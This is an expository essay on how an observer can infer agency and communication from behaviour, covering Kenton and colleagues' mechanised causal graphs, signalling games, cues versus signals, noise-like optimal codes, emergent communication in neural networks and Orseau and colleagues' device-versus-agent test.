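Cutting off W's effects shows whether the agent cares about W for its own sake. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so the arrow from X̃ to D̃ is not terminal. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ passes this test automatically, because U has no effects in the graph.

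Cutting off V's effects shows whether V's mechanism responds because of those effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves, so the arrow from Ũ to D̃ is terminal. A mouse that still turned towards the smell of cheese, even though turning no longer affected its position, would fail this test.

The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the ordinary variables. If a terminal arrow runs from W̃ to Ṽ, then V is a decision and W is a utility, meaning something the agent pursues for its own sake. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows, followed in either direction, connects their mechanisms. In the example, D is the mouse's decision, U is its utility and X is a chance variable. If no mechanism responds to any other, the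 algorithm finds no agents.

Kenton and colleagues also consider a program that recommends articles to raise the number of clicks predicted by a model of the reader. Suppose the company fitted this model to data about past readers. If readers reacted differently to recommended articles, the company would have a different model, so the mechanism for predicted clicks responds to the mechanism for readers' reactions. But the prediction doesn't affect any other ordinary variable in the graph, so cutting off its effects doesn't change this response, and the arrow between the two mechanisms is not terminal. The algorithm therefore correctly does not label the prediction a decision.

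The arrow still matters for understanding the program. Everitt and colleagues had used an ordinary game graph to argue that such a program has no incentive to control how readers' opinions change. The mechanised graph shows a path from readers' reactions to the predicted clicks and then to the program's policy, so the program adapts to how its recommendations influence people. If the company had obtained its predictions in another way, the path might not exist, but the game graph would look the same.

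### Converting a game into a mechanised graph

The third algorithm starts with a game graph, whose decisions and utilities are already labelled, and converts it into a mechanised graph. It gives each variable a mechanism and draws an arrow from a mechanism to a policy if knowing the mechanism could help the agent choose the policy. To check this for a variable V, the algorithm adds an imaginary extra cause of V and tests whether that cause could provide information about the agent's later utilities beyond what the decision and the agent's observations when making it already provide. The arrow is terminal if the decision affects one of the agent's utilities by a path that doesn't pass through another of them.

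Under the assumptions below, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph and back recovers the original. Starting with a mechanised graph is less reliable, because the game graph can't represent arrows like the one from readers' reactions to predicted clicks. Converting back to the original mechanised graph works only if every mechanism that responds to another also has a terminal arrow running into it.

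### The conditions for the proof

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Suppose one links each decision to every utility of the same agent that it affects by a path avoiding that agent's other utilities. These links must join all of an agent's decisions and utilities into one group, and no group may include two agents.
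2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent does the best it can in every situation, given what the others do.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always chooses among them in the same order of preference.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows running into them.
5. The observer can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any way that doesn't involve chance.

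The theorem therefore applies to a system that is already a game between perfect optimisers. The fourth assumption also rules out false positives by stipulation, so the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary physical process can't produce a terminal arrow. Without these assumptions, the method can still find a decision if the graph includes something the agent is trying to influence, the observer can change the world enough to make a different policy better, and the agent can notice the change. However, it may then also label some things as decisions that aren't.

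A failure to adapt is much weaker evidence than a success. Suppose the observer reduces the chance that the cheese is on the right from 90% to 45%. Left is now the better choice, but it leads to cheese only 52.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for right. Even a mouse that keeps perfect statistics would need about 1,600 trials in each direction to detect this difference reliably. An observer who stops after a hundred trials may mistake the mouse for a non-agent like the rock.

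The assumption about separate agents fails in some familiar situations, such as assistance games, in which a robot helps a person whose preferences it can't observe directly. The robot and the person have the same utility, so the second algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is correct in this case and that the mistake arises when the algorithm groups the decisions.

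The algorithm can also miss an agent whose decisions influence its utility only through another agent's policy. For example, a father might decide each morning whether to pack a sweet for his daughter, based on how she usually behaves at school. She behaves well because she wants sweets, but her behaviour on a particular day can't affect the sweet she already has. The ordinary variables contain no path from her behaviour to her sweet, so the algorithm labels both as chance. It still identifies the father's decision if he cares about rewarding good behaviour.

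### What the observer has to supply

The observer has to choose the variables before starting, and know how to measure and set each one. Each variable's values must cover every case without overlapping. The variables must also be logically independent. For instance, "the air is below 18 degrees" and "the air is above 22 degrees" can't both be true, so an observer who treats them as separate variables can't set them independently.

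The observer also has to know which nodes are ordinary variables and which are mechanisms. They then have to be able to change the mechanisms and give the system time to readjust. This is easy in a simulation and fairly easy with people, because the experimenter can tell them about a change. But it is hard to see how anyone could change the way a wild beetle's movements affect its surroundings throughout its life.

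The number of experiments can also grow quickly. Even if rules involving chance are excluded, the mouse has two possible policies, while the ice and the cheese each have four possible rules. Trying every setting of the other nodes for each of the six nodes takes 640 experiments, and the mouse has to learn again whenever its world changes. In *Discovering Agents*, a summary of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, zac_kenton (2022) was asked about the running time. He thought it would grow with the square of the number of variables, though he said he hadn't considered it in detail. The number of pairs does grow that way, but the basic algorithm may have to try every setting of the other nodes for each pair. With twenty nodes that each have two values, there are 380 ordered pairs but more than ten million experiments. More efficient methods exist, but they rely on further assumptions about the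 system.

Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that the work is mainly meant to clarify concepts, so it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it does little to help an observer find an unfamiliar agent.

### Which variables show an agent

Kenton and colleagues say themselves that their labels depend on which variables the observer includes. They give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, from which somebody makes a thermometer that may or may not give correct readings. Three observers who include different variables get different results:

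| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness of reading | Blueprint | Correctness of reading |
| Thermometer, correctness of reading | Thermometer | Correctness of reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three results are sensible descriptions of the same process. If a description leaves out the blueprint, the blueprint's influence becomes part of the thermometer's mechanism, so the thermometer itself seems to adapt to the scale people use to measure temperature. If a description leaves out whether the reading is correct, the designer seems to want a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake.

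The number of agents can also depend on which variables the observer includes. In an actor-critic system, a type of learning program, a component called the critic predicts the reward for each possible action and tries to make its predictions match the rewards. Another component, called the actor, tries to choose the action with the highest prediction. A graph that includes the predictions and both objectives contains two agents. If the observer includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward, there is one agent, which chooses actions to get rewards.

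zac_kenton expects that simplifying the variables may change how many agents the method finds, but not whether it finds any, though he has no results on this. He may be right about merging variables, but an agent can disappear if the observer leaves some out. Suppose an observer of the mouse records only its choice of direction and which of two microphones picks up its footsteps. Swapping the microphones doesn't change the mouse's policy, because it doesn't care which one hears it. The observer finds no terminal arrows and therefore no agent. An observer who adds the mouse's position and the cheese finds one, although the mouse is doing exactly the same thing.

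An agent can also disappear from a graph because the world changes. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because water makes the grass greener. If somebody replaces his grass with a type that needs less water, he may water it less, which shows that he is an agent. If the sprinkler breaks, he is no longer an agent in a graph that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still do things that the graph leaves out, such as walk around his garden.

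### Reflexes and ants

Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of agents, raised a more basic objection in a comment on the forum summary. He agreed that the definition works well once someone has divided the nodes into ordinary variables and mechanisms. But a physical system doesn't come with this division, and the observer has to know what counts as a policy before testing whether it adapts. Carey asked, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy.

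Carey also asked what it takes for a policy to respond to the consequences of an action. An action can't affect the policy that produced it, so something that exists before the action has to represent its likely effects. He asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of its desire to save the queen, and how accurate its beliefs about the coming battle have to be. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a practical way of identifying them.

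Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on the division between variables and mechanisms. He replied that the slot machine example provides a natural way to make this division, and that the paper should perhaps have featured it more prominently. In a repeated game, an observer can start with the ordinary variables and derive the mechanisms from how those variables behave over many rounds. This works well for slot machines, but the observer still has to decide what counts as a round and when learning has finished. Few events in an ant's life repeat exactly, and an ant may fight only one battle.

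Everitt answered that humans would have different spinal reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex reflects what he called an agentic decision by evolution. He gave the same answer about the ant. He also wanted to develop a notion of "proper agents", which are agents in their own right and don't inherit their agency from the process that made them. He thought humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and that the ant probably wouldn't quite.

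This reply makes the definition more consistent but much broader. A rose would have different thorns if different animals had eaten its ancestors, so the rose together with its evolution passes the same test as the ant. The idea of a proper agent would exclude the rose, but Everitt said his thoughts about it were only half developed.

### The thermostat and its designer

A thermostat is a simpler example of the same issue. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so by their definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

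Suppose somebody reverses the boiler in the toy room so that it cools the air. The strip still becomes straight in cold air, and a straight strip still turns the boiler on, so cold air now leads to more cold air. The air is in the same state as three steps earlier 76% of the time, whereas before the change it was usually in the opposite state. No part of the thermostat adapts to this change, or to a change in either of the other two rules, so the test finds no agent wherever the observer draws the boundary.

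The result changes if the observer includes an installer who wants the air to be warm and can rewire the contact but can't alter the boiler. When the boiler is reversed, the installer reverses the contact too. In a graph that runs from strip to boiler to air, the rule for switching the boiler now responds to changes in the boiler's effect on the air, but that effect doesn't respond to changes in the rule. The method therefore labels the boiler's state as a decision and the air's temperature as a utility. This is the asymmetry between thermostat and room that an observer can't find by forcing the variables one at a time. However, it comes from what the installer wants and can change, not from the thermostat itself.

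Including the creator can also make a very passive object part of an agent. If a plumber chose the rock to block the pipe, he would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together pass the test. An observer who finds only the rock can't tell whether it fell into the pipe or somebody put it there.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A trained policy usually stays fixed after training, so in general it isn't an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

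MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt through evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations. They also suggest that language models can learn from others, partly because people can teach them some things in a prompt. An observer can measure how quickly a system adapts, how well it then performs, and which changes it can handle.

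This is probably a better way to describe the thermostat, because the two verdicts then apply to different periods. The thermostat doesn't adapt during a winter, but its design may adapt over several years as engineers learn about new heaters. The *E. coli* in Horibe and Suzuki's example also adapted only on the longer timescale. The observer still has to decide how long to wait and whether to count a replacement as the same system.

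### Asking instead of changing the world

*The Intentional Agency Experiment* proposes a test in which the observer describes a hypothetical world to the system and asks what it would do there, without having to change anything. For example, the observer could ask Mr Jones whether he would still use his sprinkler if his grass needed no water, rather than dig up his lawn to find out. His answer is a potential action, which he doesn't have to carry out.

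The test works only for systems that can consider hypothetical situations, such as a person or a sophisticated robot, and not for a rock or an ant. Even a person will usually assume many other facts about the imagined world, so Mr Jones may answer a slightly different question from the one the observer meant to ask. An observer without labels also has to know which of Mr Jones's movements or sounds are the answer.

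## Recognising a communication

When the observer asks Mr Jones about his lawn, Mr Jones may nod, cough and scratch his ear within a few seconds. To an observer without labels, any of these could be his answer. Models of communication avoid this problem by listing the possible messages in advance.

### Messages that theorists label

In economics, the standard model of communication is the cheap-talk game. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Neither player's payoff depends directly on the message, so a false message doesn't in itself give the sender a lower payoff than a true one.

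Suppose the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants an action as close as possible to the number, while the sender wants an action 0.1 above it. The sender can't credibly report the exact number, because they would exaggerate if the receiver believed them. But the sender can credibly say whether the number is below or above 0.3. The receiver then chooses the middle of that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the number is exactly 0.3, the sender would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both. With a lower number the sender prefers 0.15, and with a higher one 0.65, so the sender has no reason to lie.

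An equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for each player, where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Sobel and Crawford find that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the number is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the proof that such equilibria exist in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, and the theorem still holds.

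An observer can't use the definition of cheap talk, messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, to find messages. Mr Jones's cough doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff either, and it isn't a message. Some messages do directly affect payoffs, as when a bird's alarm call draws the hawk's attention to the caller.

### How signals acquire a meaning

The philosopher David Lewis asked how signals could come to mean anything without a prior language. In the smallest of his signalling games, the world has two states, which we can take to be equally likely. The sender sees the state and sends one of two signals. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Each state has one correct act, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. Their average payoff depends on how their rules fit together:

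| Sender's rule | Receiver does act 1 on signal 1, act 2 on signal 2 | Receiver does the reverse | Receiver ignores the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The reverse | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Same signal in both states | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two codes give the best possible payoff. Skyrms (2008) explains in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* that the signals have no meaning of their own, and that their meaning depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

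Chance can determine which code a population adopts. Suppose 60% of the senders in a large population use the first code and 40% use the second, while the receivers are evenly divided. Receivers who use the first code then choose correctly 60% of the time, and the others only 40%. If successful rules spread, most receivers will soon use the first code, which makes it more successful for senders too. If instead 40% of the senders had started with the first code and 60% with the second, the population would have ended up with the second. Skyrms reports that almost every starting mixture leads to one of the two codes when the states are equally likely.

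This can fail in slightly different games. If one state occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores the signals and always does the act that suits that state earns 0.9 on average, and a population can keep doing this. With three states, a population can get stuck using one signal for two of them.

In Lewis's game, the theorist lists the states, signals and acts. Without those lists, the game is just a chain of three variables, where the first affects the second and the second affects the third. The toy room contains the same chain, since the air affects the strip and the strip affects the boiler. Knowing the strip's position removes 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the earlier air temperature, but nothing in the record identifies that position as a signal.

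### Signals and cues

Biologists can't start from a list of messages either, so they have had to define a signal another way. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) defines it as an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response also evolved. A cue also prompts an evolved response, but it didn't evolve to do so.

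| | Did the sender's behaviour evolve to affect the receiver? | Did the receiver's response evolve to be affected? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes | Yes | A dog's threat display |
| Cue | No | Yes | A predator's height |
| Coercion | Yes | No | A push |

Mutual information can't separate signals from cues, although it is the obvious statistical test. It is H(X) − H(X|Y), the number of bits that Y provides about X. Suppose a hawk is nearby half the time, and birds always see it when it is. Birds of one species call when they see the hawk, and only then. Birds of another species never call, but they take off when they see the hawk, and only then, with a clatter of wings. In both cases the neighbours flee when they hear the sound. The hawk's presence has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing whether the sound occurred removes all uncertainty about it, so the call (a signal) and the clatter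 (a cue) each carry 1 bit.

Playing recordings of the two sounds won't show the observer which one is a signal, because the neighbours flee from both even when there is no hawk. The difference lies in why the sounds exist. If the call evolved because it warned the caller's relatives, and the clatter is just a by-product of moving the wings, only the call is a signal. If no neighbour had ever responded, the first species would have gained nothing by calling, but the second would still clatter.

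A behaviour can also begin as a cue and become a signal. When a dog bared its teeth, other animals could tell it was about to bite and flee in time. Because this response made baring the teeth useful in itself, the behaviour evolved into a threat. Biologists call this process ritualisation. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* traced this process in artificial agents. The time of an agent's return to the nest was at first an unselected cue to the food's location, and selection later made it a signal.

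Ritualisation also helps to explain how communication can start. Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues (2012), in *How do communication systems emerge?*, describe the problem that a signal and its response are each useless without the other. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, communication emerged only if there was already an action that others could respond to or a reaction that others could trigger. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, likewise suggest that many extravagant traits first increased with an animal's quality for reasons other than signalling, which made them useful as cues. An observer should therefore expect to find intermediate cases.

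Taken literally, the biologists' definition excludes a signal that a castaway invents to attract a ship's attention, because the signal has no evolutionary history. A broader definition would also include signals shaped by learning or choice. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, point out that in evolution, learning and choice, the consequences of behaviour can change the rules that produce it. The castaway waves because he expects sailors to respond, so his waving qualifies under the broader definition even if he does it only once.

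### Informative signals that do no good

Shea and colleagues distinguish two kinds of content. The first, informational content, is the probability of each state given the signal, provided the signal changes at least one of these probabilities. Suppose the sender in Lewis's game uses the first code and the receiver uses the second. Every act is then wrong and the payoff is always 0, but the signal still carries 1 bit about the state, and the act still carries 1 bit about the signal. Mutual information on both sides therefore doesn't show that the signals are useful.

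Functional content requires an equilibrium maintained by evolution, learning or another selection process. The observer first works out what each player would get on average if the receiver did its best without any signals. For each state in which the sender uses the signal, the observer then calculates how much more than this each player gets and takes the smaller gain. A state counts as zero unless both players gain. The observer weights each gain by the probability of its state given the signal, then scales the results to add up to one.

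For example, suppose snakes, leopards and eagles are equally likely to threaten a troop of monkeys, and each requires a different escape. The monkeys have one call for snakes and another for both leopards and eagles, and they always respond to the second call with the escape for eagles. A correct escape is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Without calls, they could average at most 1/3. The second call leaves leopards and eagles equally likely, so its informational content is half "leopard" and half "eagle". But the monkeys' response to it earns more than 1/3 only when the threat is an eagle, so its functional content is entirely "eagle".

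A signal with a clear function can also carry little information. Suppose a snake is nearby 1% of the time, and monkeys always call when it is but also call 9% of the time when it isn't. About nine in ten calls are then false alarms, and whether the monkeys call carries only 0.03 bits of information about whether a snake is nearby. Shea and colleagues describe theories on which such a call still means "snake", because running for cover has been useful when there was one. The clattering wings carry about thirty times as much information about the hawk without being a signal. Functional content depends on payoffs, however, which a record of behaviour doesn't contain.

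### Messages that look like noise

A good code removes the patterns that could distinguish a message from noise. Suppose a weather station reports sun on half of all days, cloud on a quarter, and rain and snow on an eighth each, with every day independent of the others. If it sends 00, 01, 10 and 11 for the four types of weather, the first digit is 0 on 75% of days. A more efficient code uses 0, 10, 110 and 111. This averages 1.75 digits a day, which equals the entropy of the weather. Each digit is now equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before it, so the reports look like coin tosses to anyone without the code.

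A binary digit that someone could partly predict carries less than one bit, so a better code could shorten the message. Good compression therefore leaves digits that are nearly uniform and nearly independent. An observer can't use unpredictability, which Biehl and Polani treat as the mark of an action, to tell an efficient message from pure noise, because both have it.

Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extend this argument to light and radio. They imagine a tube with mirrored walls, in which each possible arrangement of the radiation stands for one message. The sender has a fixed average amount of energy to spend on each message and wants to convey as much information as possible. Information has the same formula as the entropy of the radiation, so the best code is the one that maximises that entropy for the given average energy. The radiation then has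 the distribution of black-body radiation, the glow of an ideal hot object, in which a state with photon energy ε contains on average 1/(exp(ε/T) − 1) photons at temperature T. If the sender opens one end of the tube, the message escapes as a beam that looks thermal to anyone who doesn't know the code. There are no subtler patterns to find, because any pattern would mean that the code was less than optimal.

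Lachmann and colleagues present this as a thought experiment and don't show how to build such a transmitter. The result also depends on what the receiver can measure. Most receivers can't tell exactly where on the detector or from what direction each photon arrives. The best message for them has the spectrum of a black body in a one-dimensional world, which is easy to distinguish from ordinary thermal radiation.

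*Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) adds practical limits to the argument, which assumes that nothing between sender and receiver absorbs the radiation. But interstellar gas and dust block some frequencies more than others. An efficient sender would avoid those frequencies, leaving sharp gaps where a natural source would fade gradually. Thermal-looking messages at wavelengths of about a nanometre would also appear to be about 3 million degrees, hotter than the surface of any star.

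A sender who wants strangers to notice a message would make it stand out. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) explains that the motion of the atoms in a gas spreads the light they emit over a range of frequencies. A signal with a narrower range than any gas could produce must therefore come from technology. It would be good evidence of a transmitter, but not necessarily of a message, because a radar beam could be just as narrow in frequency and its operators needn't be trying to communicate.

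### The one-time pad

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, analysed the extreme case of a message that looks like noise. In a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a secret key of fair coin tosses, as long as the message, and use it only once. Each transmitted digit C is M XOR K, where M is a digit of the message and K is a digit of the key. Even if M is 1 in 90% of cases, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value M has, so the transmitted text carries 0 bits of information about the message. Anyone who also has the key can recover the message exactly by calculating M = C XOR K.

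An observer who chooses a decoding key after seeing a text can easily find a message that isn't there. For any ten random digits and any ten-digit message, some key turns the digits into the message.

Suppose the receiver reads M and does act 1 if M is 1 and act 0 if M is 0. The observer sees that the act always matches M, but the transmitted digit is statistically independent of M and of the act. Because the key is random, the receiver does act 1 half the time whether the observer sets the digit to 1 or to 0. But if the observer flips every digit in transit, the act is always the opposite of M. The observer can thus show, without the key, that the digits connect M to the act.

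### Sending and listening

Researchers met related problems in the late 2010s when they trained computer programs together to see whether the programs would invent a language. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguished positive signalling from positive listening. A program shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than a blank message would. Most measures then in use tested only for signalling.

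Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to play games in which each player chose between two moves. Both players saw the payoffs, which changed at random every round. Before moving, each player sent one of four symbols without penalty. The mutual information between a player's symbol and its own next move was about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random symbols, so the players seemed to be announcing their moves.

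But when Lowe and colleagues trained new pairs and replaced every symbol with a random one before it arrived, the score was 0.198, compared with 0.202 for normal delivery. The players' original symbols never reached their partners, so the players can't have learned to make these announcements because of their effect on the other player. The researchers also varied the symbols that normally trained players received. This had almost no effect on the other player's move in 89% of the games, and in 99.9% of games with eight moves per player.

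The apparent code was a by-product of the networks' design. Each network used the same internal layers to choose its symbol and its move. These layers learned to sort the games by which move to make, so the symbol tended to vary with the move even if the part that chose the symbol had no training. With separate networks for symbols and moves, the score fell to 0.028. The symbols were also largely redundant, because a player could predict the other's move about as well from the payoffs alone.

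Tests for correlation can also miss cases where a receiver does use the messages it gets. Suppose one player always announces its move truthfully and the other always chooses the best reply. The best reply to the same announcement varies with the payoffs, so over many random games the announcement and the reply are uncorrelated. The payoffs act like the key in a one-time pad. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the message while holding constant everything else that affects the receiver. They advise against switching off the channel after training, because a neural network may perform badly on unfamiliar input even if the messages it received before meant nothing.

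Later work uses these conditions in different ways. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) stresses that informative messages don't guarantee communication, and it treats a strong causal effect on the receiver as both necessary and sufficient for listening "and thus communication". But such an effect isn't sufficient for communication. Someone who makes decisions by tossing a coin responds to every toss, although the tosses aren't communications.

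*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by how well a classifier can predict a program's actions from the messages it receives. This method needs only a record of messages and actions, but it can give a high score to a program that isn't listening. For example, if two hunters see the same prey, one hunter's messages may predict what the other does even if the other ignores them.

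*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand and adds further definitions, including one for listening "with sensitivity". *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, uses an even weaker condition, counting a receiver as listening if it actively processes a message, even if it then disregards the message. This is reasonable for people, who often hear advice and reject it, but to apply this definition an observer would have to look inside the receiver.

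### Evidence that would support the claim

To show that one thing communicates with another, the observer needs evidence that the candidate message depends on something about the sender or its surroundings. This dependence may appear only once the observer takes a key or other context into account. Changing the message alone, in the same context, should change what the receiver does. A cue can pass both tests, as the clattering wings do, so the observer also needs evidence about why the behaviour persists.

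The best evidence that a behaviour is not just a cue is that it depends on the response it gets. The observer could stop the neighbours from reacting and see whether the birds eventually give up calling. The clatter should continue, because the birds still need to take off. How long the observer has to wait depends on what maintains the behaviour. A castaway may stop waving within an hour of realising that the ship is empty, while an inherited call might take many generations to disappear. An observer who can't wait may have to rely on the history of the behaviour, such as evidence that related species without attentive neighbours never developed the call.

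A claim about what the messages mean needs a further check. The observer should work out the code from one part of the record and use it to predict the states or acts in another part. This guards against a code made up to fit the first part, but it works only if the sender keeps using the same code. Messages encrypted with a true one-time pad fail this check by design, so without the key the observer can show that messages are passing but not what they mean.

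In the toy room, the strip's position is arguably a signal to the boiler if the two are separate parties, because the installer fitted the strip for its effect on the boiler. But if the observer has drawn the boundary around both, the position is part of one agent's memory, and only heat leaves the agent.

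## Judging from behaviour whether something pursues a goal

An observer can predict when a thermostat will turn the boiler on by examining its metal strip, contact and wiring. The observer can also suppose that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is colder than that. Daniel Dennett calls the first approach the physical stance and the second the intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent that chooses its actions based on its beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks an observer is justified in taking the intentional stance when it helps to predict what the system does.

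The intentional stance helps with some systems much more than with others. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. The stance is more useful for an example from Orseau and colleagues, the network inside AlphaGo that takes a Go position and proposes a move. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the short description "it wants to win" predicts a good deal of its behaviour. The intentional stance suits the network very well even though the network only reacts to the current position and, after training, would fail Kenton and colleagues' test for adaptation.

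### Devices and agents

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They call a system a device if the observer describes it directly, with a rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. They call it an agent if the observer describes it by a goal and a tendency to choose whatever serves that goal best.

The observer draws up a list of devices and gives each device d a weight w_d, so that the weights add up to one. The probability of the recorded outputs, if the system is a device, is then

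M_d = Σ w_d × d(outputs | inputs).

The observer does the same for a list of goals, where π_u is the behaviour expected of an agent with goal u:

M_g = Σ w_u × π_u(outputs | inputs).

If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The agents in this calculation make mistakes. At each step, an agent takes one of its best actions with probability 1 − ε, choosing at random if there are several, and otherwise takes one of the remaining actions. The observer doesn't know ε and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose the system took one of the best actions for goal u in T⁺ of its T steps. Averaging over ε gives

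π_u = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)] × Π (1/nₖ).

C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to pick T⁺ steps out of T. nₖ is the number of best actions available at step k if the system took one of them, and the number of other actions available if it didn't.

### Four balloons in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent on their list has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it, which is a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic devices, or about 280 trillion. A device may also make different moves in the same context, so the observer starts by treating all possible sets of probabilities for the four moves as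 equally likely. A context that comes up N times then contributes a factor of 3! × (n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄!) / (N + 3)!, where n₁ to n₄ count how often each move followed.

For example, suppose the triangle is already moving right along an empty row and moves right ten more times. All ten steps belong to one context, so

M_d = 3! × 10! / 13! ≈ 0.0035.

This equals 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13. Under the device reading, the four moves are equally likely at first, and "right" becomes more likely each time it is observed.

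If a balloon is at the end of the row, each step was the single best one for that goal. That goal has a weight of 1/4, so it contributes 1/4 × 1/11 ≈ 0.023. The other three balloons add almost nothing if every step was wrong for them, so the probability that the observed thing is an agent is about 0.87.

Now suppose the balloon is far up and to the right, with nothing in between. Moving up would have been just as good as moving right at every step, so the goal's contribution falls by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If that goal is the only one counted, the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.006. The triangle made the same ten moves in both cases, but it is hard to predict which route it will take to a goal that allows many.

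The table gives the scores from the experiments, which are the negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g. A lower score means a better prediction, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | More probable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
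| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

The triangle that wandered on its way to the blue balloon still counts as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that few devices would have got there at all. The other triangle's turning at walls gives little reason to say that it wanted to avoid them, because avoiding walls wasn't on the list of goals and a very simple rule, "turn when there is a wall in front", would produce the same behaviour.

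If the observer assumes a single goal throughout for the triangle that changed its goal, the agent score is 92.14, and the observer clearly favours the device reading. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the goal change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). This adds only a small penalty when the goal stays the same, and it lowers this triangle's score to 30.30.

The 92% for random movement only compares two poor explanations, because the method assumes that one of the two readings is correct. An observer who gave each move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, which is better than either reading.

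### The thermostat again

Orseau and colleagues report Dennett's view that a thermostat is the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They consider it a borderline case because describing it as a mechanism and describing it as pursuing a goal are about equally simple. Their formulas give much the same answer for the toy room.

The strip is the system, the air is its input and the strip's position is its output. In a hypothetical record of twenty steps, the air is cold ten times and warm ten times, and the strip responds correctly nine times out of ten in each context. With two possible outputs, each context contributes 9! × 1! / 11! = 1/110, so M_d is 1/12,100.

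An agent that always wanted warm air would keep the strip straight throughout, but the strip was straight in only ten of the twenty steps. The goal of always having cold air fits equally badly. If these are the only two goals on the list, the probability of an agent is 0.3%. A third possible goal is to reverse the air, warming it when it is cold and cooling it when it is warm. The strip did the right thing for this goal in 18 of the 20 steps. Adding the goal to the list contributes 1/3 × 1/(21 × 190) and raises the probability to 50%.

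With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the probability would be about 76%. The two readings make nearly the same predictions, but the device reading requires estimating separate error rates for cold and warm air, while the agent reading requires only one. The probability therefore measures how compactly each reading describes the record, not whether anything in the strip represents a goal.

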